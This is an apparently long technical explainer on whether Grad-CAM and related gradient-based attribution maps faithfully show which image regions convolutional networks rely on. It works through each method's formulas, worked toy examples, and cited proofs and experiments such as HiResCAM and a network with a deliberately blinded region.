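# How reliable are Grad-CAM and other gradient-based attribution maps in large convolutional networks?

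## What an attribution map is and how it is computed

An attribution map is an array of numbers that estimate how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to a neural network's output. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the image, and many papers call it a saliency map. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network fails on certain images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests that a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a network's recommendation could learn the network's weaknesses and compensate for them. Both uses require accurate scores, but a map can look convincing even when its scores are wrong.

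Some methods compute the scores by altering parts of the image and rerunning the network after each change. Gradient-based methods, such as Grad-CAM, differentiate the network's output instead. Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* that this usually takes less computation.

### Feature maps, logits and gradients

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across its input. Each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Most layers then apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Feature maps get smaller in later layers, so the last ones are coarse, but they respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects.

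Networks differ in how they process the output of the last convolutional layer, and this matters for Grad-CAM. Older designs such as AlexNet and VGG-16 pass the feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every value can influence every output. ResNet and DenseNet average the values in each feature map (global average pooling) and pass these averages to one linear layer. Both designs produce a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

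The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes for a tiny change in the pixel's value. Backpropagation computes this rate for all pixels in a single backward pass, layer by layer, using the chain rule. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes only where the forward input was positive. Attribution uses the same algorithm as training but doesn't change the weights.

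### Maps traced back to the pixels

The plain gradient map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the logit $S_c$ of class $c$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

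The map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability, which can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and tested this by turning the maps into bounding boxes for a 2013 object localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. Gradients therefore carry some information about where objects are, though the contest did not test whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

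Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. The idea again comes from linear models, where each feature adds its coefficient times its value to the score. A pixel whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero, however large its gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that gradients vanish wherever the network's output has levelled off, even if the feature in question produced that output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the actual image $x$:

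$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class. In practice, a program changes the baseline into the image in 20 to 300 steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the difference between the image and the baseline. With enough steps, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so users can check the sum and add steps if it is off. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among all methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the straight path always treats two interchangeable features alike. Their proof doesn't specify a baseline. They recommended black for images but acknowledged that an image of pure noise represents the absence of objects just as well. With a black baseline, a black pixel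 always scores zero because it is the same as the baseline.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to picture what activates the neurons of a network without pooling layers. Their rule for the signal $R$ at a ReLU with forward input $z$ is

$$R^{\text{below}} = R^{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{\text{above}} > 0]$$

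where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron was active and a signal of −0.5 arrives from above. Ordinary backpropagation passes −0.5 on; guided backpropagation passes zero. The result is a crisp picture with clean edges, but Springenberg and colleagues pointed out themselves that it is no true gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that the rule cannot reveal features that count against a class, and the method later failed tests that randomize the network's weights.

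Plain gradient maps tend to look like static, because the derivative fluctuates strongly between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), dealt with this by averaging. They added random noise to the image many times, computed a map $R$ for each noisy copy, and took the mean:

$$R_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

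Smilkov and colleagues suggested using about 50 noisy copies of the image, with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values. SmoothGrad can be applied to any other attribution method, and it improved what they called the visual coherence of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation maps. A variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares every score in each noisy copy's map before averaging the maps. Squaring removes the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. It also gives extra weight to pixels with occasional large gradients.

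### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Instead of going back to the pixels, a method can stop at the last feature maps, which still preserve the layout of the image. Class activation mapping, or CAM, does this for networks with global average pooling. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. Apart from a constant, the logit is a weighted sum of averages, and swapping the order of the sums splits it among the cells:

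$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum on the right is the CAM score of cell $(i,j)$. CAM needs no gradients, but it works only with this architecture. To apply it to VGG-16, researchers had to replace the fully connected layers and retrain the network, which raised the classification error on ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs) from 30.38% to 33.40%.

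Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The computation starts with an ordinary forward pass and a choice of class. A backward pass then runs from that class's logit to the last convolutional layer and stops there, so every cell of every feature map has a gradient. Next, Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map to a single number, the weight $\alpha^c_k$. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero:

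$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Finally, it enlarges the small grid $L^c$ to the size of the image by interpolation.

A small example with two 2-by-2 feature maps shows the steps. The first map has values of 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, and its average gradient is 0.5. The second has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 4 in the bottom row, and its average gradient is −0.25. Multiplying each map by its average gradient and adding the results gives 2 and −0.5 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. Setting negative values to zero leaves 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, so the attribution map highlights the left half of the image, most strongly at the top.

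If only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, every cell of a feature map in that layer has the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$. Averaging the gradients therefore doesn't change them, and Grad-CAM at that layer is the same as CAM except for a constant factor and the removal of negative values. In networks with more layers after the last convolutional layer, such as VGG-16, the gradients differ from cell to cell, and averaging them can highlight regions the network did not use.

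Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from the map because they thought the cells with those values probably belonged to other classes in the picture. Without this step, the error of Grad-CAM's bounding boxes on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. They still kept the original formula because the absolute-value maps looked a bit worse to them, and because most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test could not reward a map for telling classes apart. Both reasons depend on how well the map matches what people see in the image.

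The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16 in the setup of Selvaraju and colleagues and only 7 by 7 for a ResNet-50 on an image 224 pixels wide. In the ResNet-50 case, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth, rounded blobs in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from enlarging this grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the low resolution was why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

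The Grad-CAM paper introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which recovers detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with a guided backpropagation map of the same image. The coarse Grad-CAM map determines where anything appears, and the fine lines come from guided backpropagation.

### What "importance" can mean

The methods above do not all estimate the same quantity. Plain gradients measure local sensitivity, which is how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients divides the output score among the features. A third quantity is the effect of removing a feature, measured by how far the output drops.

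These measures can disagree even on a function with a single input. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function, in a different notation, to argue against plain gradients. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Removing the input by setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. All of these values are correct, since the output does not react to small changes at $x = 2$ but would fall to 0 without the input.

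Integrated Gradients and removal agree in this case, but they differ once two features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues considered $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, but setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero.

| Meaning of importance | $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ |
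|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity (gradient) | 0 | 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ |
| Share of the score (Integrated Gradients from zero) | 1 | 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ |
| Effect of removal (one input set to zero) | 1 | 1 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ |

The Shapley value from game theory, another way to divide the score, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The baseline matters as much as the method. In the one-variable example, the input $x = 2$ has no importance under any of the three definitions when the baseline is 1.5 instead of 0. This is a practical problem with photographs because nobody can delete a pixel without replacing it with something, such as black, grey or a blur.

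In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which researchers should report with the map. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation). This much disagreement makes it hard to call a map right or wrong unless its definition of importance is stated. It does not prove that any one method is broken, since the methods may be measuring different things.

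### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects the network to use. A faithful map looks implausible whenever the network relies on something unexpected. For example, if a network recognizes a disease by a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the mark, and a radiologist will find that map absurd. A map that highlights the lungs would look right to the radiologist but would not show that the network relies on the mark.

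Plausibility is easy to check because people can mark the regions they consider relevant, but an ordinary trained network has no such reference for faithfulness. The training labels give the class of each image but not the pixels that justify it, and the weights come from an automatic search for low error that leaves no record of reasons. All the network's computations are available, and Selvaraju and colleagues remarked that one could regard the entire model as the only fully faithful explanation. But reducing those computations to one score per pixel requires a definition of importance. Wang and colleagues described the scores as unknowns in an equation. An image has many thousands of them and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit.

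Molnar gave VGG-16 a photograph of a dog beside a copy of his book, and the network classified it as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, but the book might also have influenced the network in some way nobody anticipated, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for an empirical test. Every test they could think of mixed up errors of the network, errors of the attribution method and side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. Axioms can rule out certain defects, but satisfying them does not establish that a map is useful or that its definition of importance suits the question.

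### The claims made for Grad-CAM in 2016, and its use today

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that Grad-CAM worked on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining, distinguished between classes, helped people judge which network to trust, and was more faithful to the model than existing methods. Most of their quantitative results come from VGG-16 and AlexNet. For ResNets, including one with 200 layers, they mainly showed example images.

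Grad-CAM's localization results were good for their time. On VGG-16, boxes drawn from its maps had an error of 56.51% for the network's top class, compared with 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for plain gradients. CAM did slightly better when the top five classes counted. These errors were measured against boxes that people drew, so they are evidence about the maps' plausibility.

Two experiments tested Guided Grad-CAM with users. In the first, 43 online workers saw maps of images containing two kinds of object and named the kind each map depicted. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the maps were still hard to read despite the improvement. In the second, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly, and rated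 which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favored VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it doesn't establish whether more accurate networks produce more convincing maps in general.

Selvaraju and colleagues based their claim that Grad-CAM is faithful to the network on a comparison with occlusion. They covered patches of an image one after another, recorded how the class score changed, and correlated the changes with each attribution map over 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, higher than for the older methods CAM (0.208) and guided backpropagation (0.168). But a correlation of about 0.25 is weak and leaves most of the variation in the effect of covering a patch unexplained.

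They also used Grad-CAM to uncover a bias. A VGG-16 trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, on 250 search-engine images of each, scored 82% on a test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the sexes, a retrained network scored 90%. The maps led the researchers to the bias, but the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that the maps were faithful, because balancing the data could have improved accuracy whatever the maps had shown.

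Grad-CAM is still a standard tool after ten years. Sarpong and Commey name it among the main attribution methods, and Wang and colleagues list successors such as Grad-CAM++. Free software can compute it for existing networks, including tf-keras-vis, which Molnar used for his greyhound example. Grad-CAM is especially common in medical imaging research, where researchers lay the maps over X-rays and other scans as evidence that a network responds to the diseased tissue.

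## Why Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so every cell in the map gets the same weight, even though later layers may treat the cells very differently. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each cell, so the same visual pattern can raise a class's logit when it appears at the top of the image and have no effect at the bottom. Grad-CAM may still highlight the pattern at the bottom, where the network gives it no weight.

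### A two-cell example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two cells, whose values are 1 and 4. One fully connected layer follows, with weights of 2 and 0, so the logit is $1 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 0 = 2$ and comes entirely from the first cell. The gradient of the logit with respect to each cell equals that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get 1 and multiplies both cells by this average. The resulting map has values of 1 and 4, so it is brightest at the second cell, even though that cell contributes nothing to the logit.

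| | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 1 | 4 | |
| Weight in the last layer (the gradient) | 2 | 0 | |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM score | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Grad-CAM can also get the sign of a cell's contribution wrong. If the weights are 3 and −1, their average is still 1, so Grad-CAM still returns 1 and 4. But the actual contributions are 3 and −4, so the cell with the highest Grad-CAM value is evidence against the class. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell in a feature map by the same average weight, so it can't reverse the sign of only some cells. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and their errors may partly cancel when Grad-CAM adds the maps together, so we can't infer from this example how large the error usually is.

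### HiResCAM and its proof

The flaw went unreported for four years. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described it and proposed to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

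This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In the two-cell example, it gives 2 and 0, which are the true contributions.

The proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Let $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ be the weight that connects cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant, called the bias. Then

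$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w^{c,k}_{ij}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{i,j} H^c_{ij} = S_c - b_c$$

The HiResCAM score of a cell equals the amount that the cell adds to the logit. The map leaves out the bias, but this loses no information about a particular image because the bias is the same for every image. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where each variable adds its coefficient times its value to the prediction. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a feature map with their average, so its scores no longer equal what each cell adds to the logit.

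The proof also fails for HiResCAM when the network has several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does. Two such layers can compute $\min(x, 1)$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. HiResCAM then has the same weakness as gradient times input, and gives a cell with the value 2 a score of zero although the output depends on it. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every convolutional network, and advised people who need trustworthy maps to choose a network with only one layer after the convolutions. Even then, the guarantee covers only how the logit divides among the cells, which is one of several meanings of importance, and HiResCAM had a weaker result in a pixel-removal test on breast MRI scans.

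### How far the two maps differ in trained networks

To measure the error, Draelos and Carin trained two networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, already trained on ImageNet, and replaced the global average pooling with another convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. Without this change, the two methods would have produced the same maps. They trained on 7,087 images and, on 1,449 others, measured the Euclidean distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells.

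Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes in the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes in the DenseNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because the HiResCAM map is itself the reference. The experiment therefore measures how much the two methods differ, and only the proof establishes which is right. The distances are also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the distance of a random map.

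In pictures, the Grad-CAM maps were usually larger and rounder, and crowd workers mostly judged them to be more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin traced one example step by step and suspected that averaging gives too much weight to a few feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. In that case the error makes a map look better, but it can also make a sound network look bad. On chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for the same network and scans. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network was using the wrong organ. These scans were illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

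### A network with a blind zone

An independent check needs a region that certainly has no influence on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, created one by cutting connections inside a network. They began with a theorem about a very small network: one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, and drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell satisfies

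$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the overall brightness of the patch of pixels under the cell (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is entirely black. The same bound holds for the half of the image that the network cannot use.

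With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's last step, a ReLU, sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average score across random networks is above zero. In any one random network, a cell in the disconnected half has about an even chance of a positive score. HiResCAM would score all these cells zero because their gradients are zero.

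Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem applies only to networks before training and with a single linear layer. They cited work suggesting that networks often stay close to their initial weights during training, and pointed out that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so all cells of a map share one weight and the lower half cannot be disconnected on its own. The researchers left networks like ResNet to future work.

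Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on ImageNet without its last pooling layer, so that the final feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still had the correct class among its five highest scores for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights. They thought the drop in accuracy was small because the objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly in the middle.

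Their test images had an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For the first set of 100, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another, and cropped the results so that one of the two was mainly in the blind zone. Then they computed how much of each enlarged map $\Lambda$ fell there:

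$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{blind rows}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so $\mu$ is not a plain percentage of the map's total. A correct map has $\mu = 0$, while a map with the same score everywhere would have $\mu = \sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$, or 49 when multiplied by 100. The table includes Opti-CAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues added in the shorter IJCAI 2025 version of the paper.

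| Method | What determines a feature map's weight | Joined photographs ($\mu \times 100$) | Generated images ($\mu \times 100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | score of the image masked by the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | relative fall in the score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, with active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
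| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | optimization for each image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | main pattern shared by the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | no single weight: a gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method with one weight per feature map put part of its attribution map in the blind zone. Grad-CAM put less there than a uniform map would, but the amount varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for the joined photographs. EigenCAM put slightly more there than a uniform map would. HiResCAM put nothing there, which follows from its formula because the disconnected cells have a gradient of exactly zero. This result is correct, but it doesn't show that HiResCAM's scores in the upper part of the image are accurate, because this network has three fully connected layers.

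Better weights don't solve the problem. In the two-cell example, Ablation-CAM removes the feature map, which lowers the logit from 2 to 0. The relative fall is 1, and using this as the weight gives a map of 1 and 4, the same as Grad-CAM's. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients in proportion to the cells' values, which gives a weight of $\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 0 = 0.4$ and a map of 0.4 and 1.6. These scores satisfy completeness because they add up to the logit, 2, but 80% of the total is in the wrong cell.

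The experiment proves that Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output, even in a network that classifies well. It is weaker evidence of how large the error usually is, because ordinary networks have no blind zone and each test image had an animal exactly where the error would show.

### Networks with global average pooling

In many modern networks this flaw cannot occur at the last convolutional layer. With global average pooling and one linear layer after it, all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, which is therefore also their average $\alpha^c_k$. It follows that

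$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The three expressions are the Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM maps before negative values are set to zero, except that the third differs from CAM by the factor $1/Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor. Standard ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all end this way, so replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at their last layer does not change the map.

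Recent papers often ignore this condition. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still attributes coarse maps that miss small features to the averaging of gradients, but in a standard ResNet the averaging has no effect, and the maps are coarse because the grid is coarse. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to computer viruses drawn as images and reports negligible differences between the two methods. Global average pooling guarantees such agreement, so unless the network ends differently, the result is not evidence that averaging does no harm. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, warns against treating these methods as interchangeable and recommends that researchers report how they made each map. For Grad-CAM, such a report has to include the network's final layers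 and the layer at which the map was computed.

The proof holds only for the last convolutional layer. Some users compute Grad-CAM at an earlier layer to get a finer grid, but more convolutions then lie between that layer and the logit, so the gradients differ from cell to cell and averaging them loses information. The flaw also remains in VGG networks and many face recognition systems, which pass on each cell separately instead of averaging the cells.

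*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Three networks had global average pooling and one linear layer (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3), and three had several fully connected layers (VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19). In the first group, XGrad-CAM should equal Grad-CAM, because a weighted average of identical gradients equals their plain average. The two methods had identical results on four of six measures and almost identical results on a fifth. On the sixth, the share of images in which the highlighted content raised the network's confidence, they scored 0.374 and 0.420, a gap that the mathematics does not explain. For the VGG networks, the two methods differed on all six measures.

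DD-CAM searches for a small set of feature maps that preserves the predicted class. It sets a group of feature maps to zero and reruns the final layers. If the prediction stays the same, DD-CAM discards the group; if not, it tries smaller groups. Suppose there are eight feature maps and the prediction depends only on the second and fourth. The search first discards maps 5 to 8 together, then map 1, then map 3, and stops because removing either of the remaining two would change the prediction. In networks with one linear layer, where the feature maps contribute independently, DD-CAM tests each map only once. After the search, it weights each remaining map by how far the logit falls without it, adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the result.

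When only the highlighted content remained, the average loss of confidence was smaller for DD-CAM than for Grad-CAM in both groups. It was 0.139 versus 0.153 in the networks with one linear layer, and 0.161 versus 0.191 in the VGG networks. The larger gap in the VGG networks is consistent with Grad-CAM having an additional weakness there, but it could also come from other differences between the networks, such as their accuracy. DD-CAM cannot fix that weakness, because it also gives each feature map a single weight. In the two-cell example, it would keep the only feature map and highlight the wrong cell.

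For the other group, Grad-CAM maps give each cell's contribution exactly, except for the negative ones, yet Grad-CAM did worse than a method that leaves out most of the feature maps. A good score on this measure evidently depends on something other than an exact division of the logit, so caution is needed in interpreting it. Caution is also needed with a comparison by Khadka and colleagues, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They compared the maps of a DenseNet-121 with boxes drawn by radiologists on 1,000 chest X-rays. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.263 for DD-CAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM.

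### From cells to pixels

Even an exact division of the logit among cells does not show which pixels mattered. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) describes the division another way, by applying the last linear layer to each cell separately. Every cell then gets a logit for every class, and the image's logit for a class is exactly the average of its cells' logits for that class. But each cell is the result of many convolutions and can depend on pixels far outside the square it covers in the enlarged map.

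In the network with the blind zone, only the top five rows of the 14 by 14 grid were connected to the output. Each row covers 16 rows of pixels, so these cells cover the top 80 rows of the image, but pixels down to row 170 could affect the output. HiResCAM gives the cells below the fifth row a score of zero, so its enlarged map is dark over most of the 90 rows of pixels in between, even though the network could use them. HiResCAM passed the test because it highlights nothing in the blind zone, but a dark area in its map does not mean that the pixels there had no effect.

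In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested which pixels affect a single cell of a trained network's final 7 by 7 grid. They changed the image in 500 small steps to push the cell's values towards zero and recorded which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on the body and much of the background. In face recognition networks, the mismatch between a cell's position and the pixels it depended on grew with depth. Cells of a 34-layer network depended mostly on the area beneath them, but in networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the middle of the face.

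Zhang and Günther concluded that CAM-based methods are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence for this is a few example images, and their technique also follows gradients back to the pixels, so its results may contain errors too. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a bright cell does not necessarily get its value from the pixels under it.

Hiding parts of the image is another way to test this. Karjauv checked which class each cell of a network predicted, and counted the ImageNet photographs in which at least one cell outside the object's bounding box predicted the object's class. He then blanked out the object and repeated the count.

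| Network | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |

In EfficientNet, the share fell by more than half when the object was blanked out, so many background cells were apparently responding to the object itself. A Grad-CAM map would place that evidence in the background. In ResNet-50, the share fell only a little, which suggests that most of these cells responded to the surroundings, as one would assume from the map. The comparison is rough because an image with a blanked-out object is an unusual input for the network, and for some classes the background predictions became more frequent after the blanking.

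Enlarging the map adds a different error, because interpolation inserts values that the network never produced, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 between neighbouring cells with scores of 0 and 1. The outline of a highlighted area is therefore not evidence of what the network used, even when it happens to follow the edge of an object. Khadka and colleagues list the loss of spatial precision as a limitation of DD-CAM as well.

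*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM removes the negative regions. These regions are the evidence against the class. If two cells contribute 5 and −3, the logit is 2, but the map contains 5 and 0. Contributions of 5 and 0 produce the same map, even though the logit is then 5. A user therefore can't tell from the map whether the network found evidence against the class, although in a standard ResNet this information would have been available without extra computation.

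Whether a contribution counts as negative depends partly on an arbitrary choice made in training. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding the same amount to the logits of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts the importance scores. For example, a network with global average pooling might have one feature map, again with the values 1 and 4, and a weight of 2 for the predicted class and 1 for the only other class. CAM then gives the predicted class scores of 2 and 8. Subtracting 2 from both weights leaves the difference between the two logits, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged for every image, but the predicted class now has a weight of 0 and its map is blank.

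Two networks that give the same probabilities for every image can have different Grad-CAM maps, even though each map exactly describes its own network's logit. *Beyond Softmax* proposes copying the final layer, training the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and drawing the maps from the copy. This makes the sign of a score clearer, but the maps then describe the copy rather than the layer that made the original prediction.

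## Mathematical limits of gradients traced back to pixels

Tracing a score back to the pixels avoids the mismatch between cells and pixels, but the signal then has to pass through every layer of the network. Several mathematical results describe what can go wrong. They rest on different assumptions and cover different methods, and only some apply to Grad-CAM, which stops at the last convolutional layer.

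### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image

Guided backpropagation produces clean pictures because it sets negative signals to zero on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple network this step reproduces the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, and all its weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. If $N$ is large enough, the guided backpropagation map for any class $k$ satisfies

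$$s_k^{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx x$$

where $x$ is the image and both sides have the same overall brightness. The plain gradient map of the same network is approximately random noise.

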